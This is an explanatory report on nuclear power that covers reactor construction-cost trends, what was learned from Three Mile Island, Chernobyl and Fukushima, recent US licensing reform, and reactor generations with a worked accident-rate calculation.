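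Koomey and colleagues also criticised the data. Lovering and colleagues had not released their figures with the paper, so nobody could check them. The Korean costs came from the country's utility without an independent audit. The French costs came from the Court of Auditors, which had left about €10 billion of engineering and start-up spending out of its total. Koomey and colleagues added that the paper's own graphs showed costs rising from the 1970s onwards in almost every country apart from South Korea.

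In *Apples and oranges* (2017), Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied that interest rates and financing vary so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in construction costs. They accused their critics of confusing that trend with cost overruns. The Breakthrough Institute's summary now offers the cost data for download, which addresses the complaint about secrecy but not the lack of an audit of the Korean data.

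An investor needs to know the total cost, but overnight cost is a fairer test of whether builders improved, because they did not control the interest rates of the 1970s. However, overnight cost understates the added cost when builders take longer to finish a reactor, which is itself a failure to learn.

Both groups accept that American costs rose steeply and that South Korea is an exception, but they disagree mainly about what this history means. Koomey and colleagues think reactors are prone to rising costs because workers assemble each one on site, whereas factories make solar panels by the million. Lovering and colleagues think national institutions matter more. If the South Korean figures are right, costs fell in at least one country, so increases are not inevitable.

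### China

China is a second, larger possible exception. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, compiled construction costs from public sources and found that China's overnight cost per kilowatt had halved by the early 2000s and has stayed roughly level since. By their figures, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s.

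They give most of the credit to domestic supply. China first imported reactors, while its own firms did the civil engineering and made the simpler parts. From 2005 to 2010, its manufacturers moved on to complex safety-critical components, and the country built about 30 reactors of two domestic models. Some Chinese-made parts, including tubes, ring cranes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imports.

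Liu and colleagues also credit stable regulation, standard designs, cheap state loans and steady electricity prices. Chinese builders typically take five or six years per reactor, roughly half as long as French and American builders.

China succeeded in controlling costs, but its record is weaker evidence of learning by doing. A country can replace expensive imports with cheaper domestic parts only once. Costs halved when China had only a handful of reactors, then stayed flat while the fleet grew to 58 by 2024, so the learning rate over that expansion is close to zero.

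Flat costs may still hide some learning, because Chinese designers added safety features after the Fukushima accident in 2011. If a safer reactor costs no more than its predecessor, savings elsewhere have offset the cost of the added features. The available figures are not good enough to determine the size of those savings. Liu and colleagues show that plants with a larger share of Chinese parts cost less, but those plants also tended to be built later, when builders had more experience. Eash-Gates and colleagues had earlier warned that independently verified costs from China, Japan and South Korea were largely missing.

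### Repeating a design in the United States

American cost estimators have long assumed that later copies of a reactor will be cheaper than the first. One international guideline allows for a 6% fall in cost with each doubling of capacity once the industry has built 8,000 megawatts of a design. Eash-Gates and colleagues tested this assumption on 107 American plants and found that, across the industry, costs rose 115% with each doubling (a learning rate of −115%). Costs also rose within all four standard designs that had passed 8,000 megawatts, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

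American plants with the same reactor rarely had the same overall design, so this does not necessarily contradict the saving that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found. Utilities hired many different architect-engineers, who designed different buildings and systems around the reactor. Safety rules also changed during construction. An American builder working on a tenth "standard" reactor might therefore be doing much of the work for the first time.

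The most recent American test is Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, which use Westinghouse's AP1000 design and entered service in 2023 and 2024. The initial estimate for the pair was $14 billion. S&P Global (2024) reported testimony to state regulators that put the total at $32 billion to $35 billion or higher, including financing. At V.C. Summer in South Carolina, another AP1000 project, the owners abandoned both reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

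Work at Vogtle began before the designs were complete, managers repeatedly set unrealistic schedules, experienced workers were scarce, and crews often had to redo defective work, according to a US Department of Energy report summarized in AP News' *Georgia nuclear rebirth arrives 7 years late* (2023). Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and V.C. Summer installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed.

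A second project could avoid most of these problems. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* argues that the overruns on a first plant can shrink on later ones as builders standardize the design and apply lessons from earlier projects. Tim Echols, one of Georgia's utility regulators, told S&P Global, "We paid the learning curve for all of America," but added that he would want federal protection against overruns before voting for another reactor.

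Vogtle cannot show how large the saving would be because its two units were built side by side. The second had little time to benefit from the first, and they shared many of the same delays. The saving also depends on how soon the next project starts, since builders may lose skills between projects. Grubler noted that by 2009 the French-built reactor at Olkiluoto in Finland was at least three years late and 50% over budget, and that observers wondered whether its builders had lost critical skills since their previous order in 1992.

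### Three Mile Island and the cost of backfits

Vogtle's builders caused many of their own problems. Advocates of nuclear power more often blame regulation, and their best evidence comes from the plants under construction when Three Mile Island melted down in March 1979.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused licensing and then issued hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to plants already running or half built. A required safety change to such a plant is called a backfit. A designer can move a pipe on a drawing before construction starts, but once the concrete has set, workers may have to cut out the pipe and its supports and install new ones. They may also have to repeat the inspections while other crews wait for access.

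Lovering and colleagues compared reactors finished before the accident with those under construction at the time and finished later. The later group had a median overnight cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. Overnight cost excludes interest, so the increase must have come from the construction work itself. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke calls rule changes during construction the best-documented cause of the increase in American costs.

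The comparison probably overstates the effect of the accident. Projects that were already slow and badly run in 1979 were more likely to be unfinished, so the later group included disproportionately many troubled plants. The unfinished reactors had also generally been started later, when costs were already rising.

After adjusting for reactor size, experience, electricity demand and the general trend over time, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that the accident was associated with construction times about 31% longer in the United States. Combined with their estimates of how delay affects cost, this implies a cost increase of between a third and two-thirds, compared with 180% in the simple comparison. Their method may instead understate the increase, because a general time trend absorbs any gradual tightening of the rules.

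American costs were also rising before the Three Mile Island accident. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* cites a 190% rise in costs among 48 reactors begun in 1967 or later and finished before the accident. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before it.

The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay by a co-author of the 349-reactor study, attributes part of the earlier rise to regulation as well. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that reactor licensing had to follow the new environmental law. Licensing stopped for two years while officials rewrote their standards. Reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25% more. That effect is much too small to explain a 190% rise.

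### Regulation, management and size

Eash-Gates and colleagues used a federal cost database to break down the rise in the cost of one type of Westinghouse plant between 1976 and 1987, while the reactor design stayed the same. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. The database's compilers blamed new safety rules, but also rework, constantly changing designs, inflexible quality checks and low morale, some of which were reactions to the rules.

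A survey of workers at six plants suggests that management was more to blame. Skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, had too little space, or had to wait for other crews.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then examined the containment building in detail. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety inspection and supervision that slowed work on site, and a similar share to redesign, which had several purposes including safety. Most of the rest came from declining productivity that they could not tie directly to safety rules. The containment building accounts for only 3% to 4% of a plant's direct and indirect cost, so these shares are at best a rough guide to cost increases across the whole plant.

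Costs also varied widely among plants under the same federal rules. In the data of Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, American reactors completed in 1986 cost from €2,000 per kilowatt at Catawba 2 to €6,250 at Hope Creek. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, yet its builders finished it in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt. Regulation cannot account for a threefold difference between two plants completed in the same year, though it may have raised the cost of every plant.

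Costs in France more than doubled, although Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 of French regulators acting independently of the government and the industry. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also found no significant effect of Three Mile Island on French costs. Design changes and slower ordering can evidently raise costs without the regulatory upheaval that American builders faced.

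The evidence on size is less clear. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that larger French reactors cost more per megawatt. When Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel added American data and treated delay separately, they found that a 10% increase in size instead cut the cost per megawatt by about 5%, even though larger reactors took longer to build. The later result is more credible because the larger French reactors were also newer and more complicated, and those design changes probably contributed more to the higher costs than size did.

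Regulation was therefore a major cause of the American cost increase, especially where rules changed during construction. Weak management and unstable designs raised costs further, partly because an incomplete design is easier to disrupt. None of the studies separates these causes well enough to show reliably how much each contributed.

### Why a more expensive reactor may be a safer one

A cost learning rate counts every cost increase as a failure to learn, but some of the extra money paid for safety features. The EPR, the large European design at Olkiluoto, has two containment structures and four independent back-up cooling systems. The Breakthrough Institute essay estimates that it needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. The AP1000 has a separate steel containment vessel that allows air to cool the reactor without pumps, but the steel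 has to be five times as thick as in the older design.

Statistical studies find a similar trade-off between safety and cost. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that French reactors with fewer unplanned scrams and less lost output had cost more to build. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that costs rose with a country's stock of nuclear patents, whereas innovation in other energy technologies usually lowers them. They attribute this to safety authorities, whose demands led inventors to work on safer reactors rather than cheaper ones.

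A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a learning rate. Suppose builders cut the cost of building the same reactor by 10% with every doubling of experience. After four doublings, they can build the original reactor for 66% of its first cost. Over the same period, safety requirements double the amount of work in each reactor, so a new reactor costs 131% of the original. An economist would calculate a learning rate of about −7%, even though the builders improved steadily and the new reactor has more protection.

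A manufacturer can also lower its costs, and so improve its learning rate, by leaving out a back-up pump. The cost trends are therefore not evidence that reactors were becoming safer in the 1960s, when costs fell, or more dangerous in the 1970s, when costs rose.

Higher spending does not prove that safety improved either. The Breakthrough Institute essay argues that American rules improved safety very little, because reactors were already extremely safe. The Three Mile Island accident happened before any of the later requirements were in place, and people within 50 miles received an average radiation dose of about a sixth of a chest X-ray. But the dose was that small mainly because the containment worked well. It does not show how often cores would have melted under the old rules, and many of the new rules were meant to make meltdowns less frequent.

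Costs also affect how lessons spread, because a new design helps only if someone can afford to build it. After American utilities stopped ordering reactors, they applied the lessons of the 1970s mostly by backfitting existing plants, and the country gained little experience with designs that incorporated those lessons from the start.

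## What was learned from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Reactors can become safer through use only if people find out why a failure happened and change other plants as well as the one that failed. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima each led to extensive changes in equipment, training and oversight. But each accident followed an earlier event that had exposed much the same weakness, and the people who could have corrected it had not done so.

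### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, water stopped flowing to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor, probably because of a fault in the equipment that purifies it. The back-up supply did not help at first, possibly because workers had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. The cooling water around the core grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some of it out, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

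At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that a valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam, fill with water, and they saw its level rising. It was rising even though the core was losing water, because water was boiling in the reactor and the steam pushed water up into the tank and out through the open valve. Kemeny's commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut the flow, even with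 the valve open.

The control room made the mistake harder to notice. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour and a half behind. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, a sign of escaping steam, but it had already been hot for weeks. A plant procedure required the operators to close a second valve when the pipe was hot, and nobody had done so.

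### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. As at Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. But Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power, and the crew closed a second valve after about 20 minutes, so the event had no serious consequences.

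Several people recognized the danger. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error. That April, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent an analysis to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to answer. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told the companies running the reactors what their operators should do.

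The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a senior engineer's request for clearer instructions "fell between the cracks" at Babcock & Wilcox 13 months before the accident. Relief valves had by then stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company had not told its customers. The NRC focused mostly on sudden breaks in large pipes, although a government-sponsored study had found in the mid-1970s that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences.

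Even if someone had sent Three Mile Island a warning, it might not have reached the operators. Analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants. Their summaries could take months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on the subject.

The plant's owner had also drawn a poor lesson from its own experience. After the relief valve stuck open a year before the accident, it installed the indicator light that later misled the operators.

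### Training and oversight after 1979

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share operating experience. Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral from the nuclear navy. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, call INPO a private regulatory bureaucracy that the industry funds. They think it is effective partly because it deals separately with workers, managers and senior executives. Before the accident, many executives had treated a reactor like any other power station and cared mainly about its output.

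The Three Mile Island operators had trained on a simulator that could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level with falling pressure. The NRC later required simulators that matched the trainees' own control room, displays of the most important safety readings, and an engineer on every shift. New emergency procedures told operators to respond to symptoms, such as too little cooling, without first identifying the fault. With such a procedure, the operators could have kept the water flowing without knowing about the stuck valve.

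The NRC also changed how it collected information. *No Undue Risk*, the agency's history of its own safety work, describes how the NRC made a trial programme of resident inspectors permanent at every plant. The agency created an office to look for precursors, small events that could lead to a core melt if combined with other failures. It also began research on how a melting core behaves, which had not been a priority because the agency had considered a melt too unlikely.

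Some of the results took more than a decade to appear. After a policy statement in 1985, the NRC had owners search their plants for weaknesses, and the owners chose to make more than 500 improvements. About half were changes to equipment, such as extra diesel generators, and the rest were to procedures and training. Most owners did not calculate how much safer their plants had become, but those that did reported a lower risk of core damage.

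### The scram at Chernobyl

Chernobyl's fourth reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that holds its fuel in more than 1,600 pressure tubes inside a stack of graphite. On 25 April 1986 its staff were preparing to test whether a turbine slowing to a stop could briefly power the cooling pumps after a loss of outside electricity.

The operators at Chernobyl planned to run their test at a heat output of 700 megawatts, but after some 11 hours at half power the output fell to 30 megawatts. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up and holding back the chain reaction. The operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to compensate but still reached only 200 megawatts, so they changed the test conditions on the spot and went ahead.

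The water entering the core was already close to boiling. Four of the eight pumps slowed with the turbine, and more of the water turned to steam, which strengthened the reaction in this design. The operators then triggered an emergency shutdown. A length of graphite hung below each control rod, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the rods began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and strengthened the reaction there. The rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully. The power surge burst many of the fuel tubes, and the steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover plate, breaking the rest. The space around the core could withstand the steam from only two broken tubes.

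This explanation took years to emerge. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts said the operators had caused the accident by breaking the rules, and an international advisory group to the IAEA found their account plausible. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect of the rods in 1987. The advisory group revised its report in 1992 and put more of the blame on the design. The operators had been accused of running the reactor below 700 megawatts, which no rule had forbidden, and of switching off the emergency cooling, which the chief engineer had approved. The group still considered some of their actions badly mistaken, especially their improvised changes to the test. It was not certain what had started the surge, but thought the scram had probably been decisive.

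According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear spokesmen also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error as they tried to reassure the public about their own reactors. Perrow had predicted that investigators would tend to blame operators, and for several years the official account of Chernobyl, the worst accident in the industry's history, did so.

### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

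On 30 November 1975, the first large RBMK, at Leningrad, suffered fuel damage and released radioactive material. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in one fuel tube. A Soviet inquiry published in 1991, which the IAEA translated and printed with the advisory group's report, found this unconvincing. It pointed out that in 1976 the ministry in charge had set up a commission to refine the safety requirements for RBMKs. The Kurchatov Institute, a Soviet nuclear research centre, called for an additional, faster emergency shutdown system, but the commission recommended only further study of whether the existing one was adequate. The designers did not build a faster system until after Chernobyl. Officials never told the operators of other RBMKs the real cause of the Leningrad accident.

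One precaution reached Chernobyl without an explanation of its purpose. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Soviet authorities added limits on rod withdrawal to the operating rules after 1975. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue if the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods remained in the core, and they had to shut down at fewer than 15. Staff at Chernobyl thought the limits were meant to help them spread the power evenly through the core. They did not know that withdrawing too many rods also made steam strengthen the reaction more and weakened the emergency shutdown. The control desk did not show the equivalent number of rods, which a computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate.

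Late in 1983, tests on two new reactors showed that an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power. One was at Ignalina in Lithuania, and the other was the reactor at Chernobyl that exploded in 1986. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised to change the control rods and limit how many could be fully withdrawn. Neither change was in place at the time of the accident, two and a half years later. The advisory group reported a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

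Soviet engineers had found the main faults and proposed remedies well before the Chernobyl accident. But no independent regulator could force the designers to act, and the ministry's secrecy kept operators from learning enough to protect themselves. Running RBMKs for more years would have produced more findings like the one at Ignalina without giving anyone a stronger reason to act on them.

### Repairs to the Soviet reactors

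Soviet engineers modified the RBMK reactors quickly after 1986. By 1992, officials had told the advisory group that every operating RBMK had a new fast shutdown system, with 24 extra rods that could stop the reaction in less than 2.5 seconds. Engineers also redesigned the existing rods and cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. They added fixed neutron absorbers and used more highly enriched fuel, so that steam would strengthen the reaction less. New rules set a minimum operating power of 700 megawatts and required two keys to switch off the emergency protection. The group based its account of these changes on Soviet statements, not on its own inspections.

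Few of these repairs mattered to countries with other kinds of reactor. The accident's more general lessons were about strong containment, operator training and designs that keep the reactor safe without human action. Blandford and May found that by 2012 all new reactors had an effective containment building, but few had the better passive safety features, because these complicated licensing and made the investment riskier.

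Reactor owners also created the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 as a global version of INPO. It let Soviet and Western operators exchange information directly. But Blandford and May say it has little authority over its members, so it mainly shares information and cannot make a company act on it.

### The flood at Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started to power the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high swept over the site, where Units 1 to 4 stood about 10 metres above the sea. It flooded the generators and the equipment that distributed their power, but one air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working and supplied enough electricity to save Units 5 and 6.

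At the other units, workers tried to cool the reactors with little light and few working instruments. They planned to inject seawater with portable pumps, but the pumps could not push water into a reactor until workers had lowered its pressure. The official inquiries blamed part of the delay in cooling the reactors on poor communication between the site, the company's headquarters and the government. The fuel overheated and produced hydrogen, which exploded. The first explosion damaged hoses and cables that crews had laid for neighbouring reactors. Plans for an accident at a single reactor had not addressed this problem.

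### Blayais and the tsunami evidence

On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm combined with a high tide drove water over the sea walls of the Blayais plant, on an estuary in south-western France. The plant lost most of its power supplies, and diesel generators took over at two of its four reactors. At Unit 1, flooding disabled one of the two pairs of pumps that supply essential cooling water. Losing the other pair would have endangered the plant. The walls were 4.75 to 5.2 metres high. The owner, EDF, had announced a plan to raise them to 5.7 metres but had delayed the work.

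EDF and its advisers then spent seven years reviewing how several hazards could combine. The company raised dikes, sealed doors and wrote stricter procedures for flood warnings at most of the French plants considered at risk, at an estimated cost of €110 million. Blandford and May think France learned from the flood, but find it unclear what other countries learned. Information about the flood was public, and an American regulatory conference included an EDF presentation on it in March 2010, a year before Fukushima.

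Japan had more direct warnings. Geologists had found sand that a huge tsunami left far inland on the same coast in 869. In 2002 a government panel concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench offshore. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, used this conclusion to calculate that water could reach a height of 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method further and did not build new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

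In a report to the IAEA that June, the Japanese government acknowledged that the plant's tsunami defences relied on folklore and traces of past waves, without adequately considering how often large earthquakes recur. TEPCO's managers had waited for better evidence before spending the money because the new calculation was uncertain. Japan's nuclear regulator, which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, did not force them to decide sooner.

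### Power, pumps and vents after 2011

Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in September 2012 and issued new safety standards in July 2013. Before restarting their reactors, owners had to reassess earthquake and tsunami hazards, protect their plants against flooding, and provide back-up power that a single flood could not disable.

After Fukushima, a task force at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took about 90 days to make twelve recommendations. In March 2012 the NRC ordered plant owners to prepare for a long loss of power at every reactor on a site at once. The industry bought portable pumps and generators for each plant and opened two national depots to store more of them.

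A filtered vent lets operators release steam from a containment building before the pressure breaks it, while water, sand or metal fibres trap most of the radioactive particles. Sweden had fitted its reactors with them by the end of the 1980s, and France and Germany followed. No Japanese power reactor had one at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and Japan included them in its new standards only afterwards. The NRC ordered stronger vents for reactors with containments like Fukushima's, but decided not to require filters.

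| Measure | First adopted or proposed | Wider adoption | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' association for sharing experience | United States, 1979 | Worldwide, 1989 | 10 years |
| Faster shutdown for RBMKs | Proposed by a Soviet institute, 1976 | All RBMKs, after 1986 | At least 10 years |
| Filtered vents | Sweden, 1980s | Japan, after 2011; not required in the United States | About 25 years |
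| Review of flood defences after a near miss | France, after 1999 | Japan and the United States, after 2011 | About 12 years |

Apart from the operators' association, the measures were adopted more widely only after another accident had shown the same need. Even the association became worldwide only after Chernobyl.

### Why lessons stop at borders

Blandford and May conclude that the industry has learned unevenly, especially across national boundaries. All three major accidents had precursors, often at another plant or in another country. People elsewhere tended to dismiss an accident because they built or operated their reactors differently, or believed they understood the physics involved. None of these excuses applied after Fukushima, since many countries had reactors of the same design and nobody could predict earthquakes precisely.

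They also found that companies more readily adopted lessons that made plants run better, such as standard procedures, than lessons that required immediate spending to guard against a disaster that might never happen, such as higher flood walls. This judgement is based on a handful of cases, but it fits the three warnings. However, better instructions for a stuck valve would have cost very little, so expense cannot explain every failure.

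Rare events are especially hard for one owner to learn from. Suppose a coastal plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flood that exceeds its defences. Over a 60-year life, the chance of at least one such flood is about 6%, so most owners will never see one. Across 50 such plants with independent risks, there would be one every 20 years on average, and the chance of at least one in 60 years is about 95%. An owner who looks only at its own plant will usually conclude that its walls are high enough, so owners have to pool their experience to find out that some are not.

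Spending on precautions could be worthwhile even for one plant. Blandford and May estimate that the Fukushima accident cost $30 billion to $100 billion, and that precautions costing about $1 billion could have reduced some of the worst consequences. A 6% chance of such an accident over the plant's life amounts to an expected loss of $1.8 billion to $6 billion. This comparison relies on hindsight, because TEPCO did not know in 2008 which precautions it would need.

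Blandford and May consider INPO quite effective within the United States, and they praise its balance of openness and privacy. Its inspectors include experienced staff from other plants, who can recognise weaknesses that a manager might hide from an outsider. INPO keeps its ratings of individual plants private so that criticism can be frank, but the plants' safety incidents and performance results are public. Insurers use the ratings to set premiums, which gives a badly rated company a financial reason to improve. WANO offers companies no comparable incentive, and differences in national laws and policies make the American arrangement hard to copy elsewhere.

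Unplanned shutdowns at American plants became much rarer after 1979, but the NRC was changing its rules at the same time, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Confidentiality also stops outsiders from checking whether INPO's reviews work, and the reviews have failed badly at least once. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. In places, only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding in the cooling water. The owner, the NRC and INPO had all missed or mishandled the signs. An NRC task force later found that few people in the United States knew about other countries' experience with similar parts, and that those who did had sometimes wrongly decided it did not apply to their plants.

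A regulator can order safety measures that an industry association can only recommend. The NRC required the owner of the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska to protect it against a flood 1,014 feet above sea level, which the owner contested for a time. In June 2011 the Missouri River surrounded the plant and rose to nearly 1,007 feet, about two feet below the top of the plant's existing barriers at 1,009 feet.

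### Faster licensing in the United States

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up the approval of new reactors in the US. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* required the agency to decide on applications within 18 months. It also required the agency to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, and the rule that plants must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The final rules were due in November 2026.

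The administration argues that excessive caution also does harm. According to the order, the NRC had approved few reactors since 1978, charged applicants by the hour for slow reviews, and guarded against remote risks without considering the economic and strategic harm of having too little nuclear power. The administration wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to supply industries such as artificial intelligence. It also argues that newer designs are safer, so regulatory delays keep the country dependent on older ones.

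Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is being used to justify weaker oversight. They write that these companies have asked for 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. New reactors could not meet that deadline even with much faster licensing. They object that officials are discarding established radiation standards without well-tested replacements and making the regulator less independent. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the reactor firms that will supply them.

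Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise plans to have language models draft licensing documents. Engineers write these documents partly to work out why a plant is safe, and they could lose that understanding if they only review generated text.

They mostly predict ways safety could suffer rather than identify plants where it has. The dispute over low doses also has little to do with whether operators report a stuck valve or whether anyone responds. Other parts of the order are more relevant to that, as they called for a less burdensome system of reactor oversight, stricter limits on when the NRC can demand design changes during construction, and the smallest advisory committee on reactor safety that the law allows. That committee received the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer's analysis before Three Mile Island and the warning still led to no action, so keeping the committee large would not be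 enough. But a smaller committee has less time to follow up such warnings.

The NRC's independence is also in question. Blandford and May noted in 2012 that a president could remove a commissioner only for just cause. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no reason.

The limit on design changes is easier to defend, because changes during construction were a major cause of the cost increases after 1979. But it would matter most if the United States built quickly. Although a faster programme produces operating experience sooner, more of its reactors are already built or half built before anyone can use that experience. Suppose a new design takes five years to build. If companies start one reactor a year, about five will be under construction or complete when the first begins operating. If they start four a year, there will be about 20. Fixing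 a design problem found at the first reactor would then require backfits at 20 reactors instead of five, and the NRC would have less power to order them.

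## Reactor generations and their calculated accident rates

Engineers can apply the lessons of an accident more easily to a new reactor than to an old one. The industry groups its designs into numbered generations, and vendors calculate that the newest would suffer core damage roughly a hundred times less often than the plants of the 1970s. No new design has run long enough to confirm this, so the claim depends on the accuracy of the calculations.

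### The five generations

The US Department of Energy began numbering reactor generations around 2000, when it was looking for partners to research future reactors. Ten countries joined, and the Generation IV International Forum's *A Technology Roadmap for Generation IV Nuclear Energy Systems* (2002) set out the version most later writers follow. The planners called their future reactors Generation IV and sorted all earlier reactors into the preceding generations.

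| Generation | Period | Examples | Approach to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1950s and 1960s | Shippingport and Dresden 1 in the United States, Britain's Magnox reactors | Prototypes with many different coolants and fuels |
| II | From the late 1960s | Most reactors now running, including American and French pressurized-water reactors, Canada's CANDU and the Soviet RBMK | Emergency cooling mostly by electric pumps, with diesel generators as back-up |
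| III | 1990s | ABWR, System 80+, AP600 | Improved Generation II designs, some with passive cooling |
| III+ | From about 2000 | AP1000, EPR, VVER-1200 | More passive cooling or more separate back-ups, and provision for a melted core |
| IV | Planned for about 2030 | Six types, with coolants such as sodium, lead, helium and molten salt | Different coolants and fuels, with different ways of failing |

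The boundaries between reactor generations are loose. The World Nuclear Association's *Advanced Nuclear Power Reactors* calls the distinction between Generations II and III arbitrary, and the Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance* points out that nobody clearly defined what made a design III+. Goldberg and Rosner (2011), in *Nuclear Reactors*, list South Korea's APR1400 as Generation III in a table but as III+ in their text. They class pebble-bed reactors, which hold their fuel in graphite balls, as Generation IV, but Marcus and Levin (2002), in *New Designs for the Nuclear Renaissance*, had put a pebble-bed design in III+.

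BMK's *Generation IV reactors*, a 2024 briefing from Austria's climate ministry, argues that each generation learns from the one before only in light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, even though all the generations are numbered as a single sequence. It says that, by the same standard, Generation IV designs are closer to early Generation I prototypes. The first reactor to generate electricity, in 1951, was a fast reactor with a liquid-metal coolant, as are two of the six Generation IV types. The University of Idaho's *Commercial nuclear power* describes many Generation IV concepts as Generation I designs on a larger scale. A company that switches from water to sodium can no longer rely on much of what the industry has learned about pumps, valves and leaks.

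Generation II also includes different types of reactor, among them the three types involved in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Comparing accident counts by generation would therefore make newer designs look safer for avoiding the faults of the RBMK, the Chernobyl type, even though most Generation II reactors never had those faults.

### How engineers calculate an accident rate

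A probabilistic risk assessment begins with a list of initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and an estimate of how often each occurs. For each event, analysts draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path through the tree is a sequence, and some sequences end in core damage. To find the chance that a system fails, the analysts draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They then add up the damaging sequences:

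core damage frequency = Σ (frequency of initiating event × probability that the safeguards against it fail)

For example, suppose a plant has two diesel generators, and each fails 2% of the times it is needed: 1.2% because the engine won't start, 0.5% because mechanics have taken it apart, and 0.3% because a switch sticks. The fault tree adds these probabilities because any one of the problems stops the diesel. The plant loses all diesel power only if both diesels fail, so the fault tree multiplies their probabilities: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

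That multiplication is valid only if the diesels fail independently. Suppose they share a fuel supply, and contaminated fuel stops both on one occasion in 1,000. The chance of losing both rises to about 0.0014, and most of that comes from the fuel. Engineers call the failure of both diesels from a shared source a common-cause failure.

The plant also has a pump that runs on steam from the reactor and can cool the core until power returns, but it fails to do so one time in ten. The last two items on the list are two kinds of pipe break.

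| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Safeguards that must fail | Probability that they fail | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 0.05 | Both diesels (0.0014), then the steam pump (0.1) | 0.00014 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Small pipe break | 0.002 | Emergency water supply | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Large pipe break | 0.0001 | Emergency water supply at full flow | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
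| Total | | | | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

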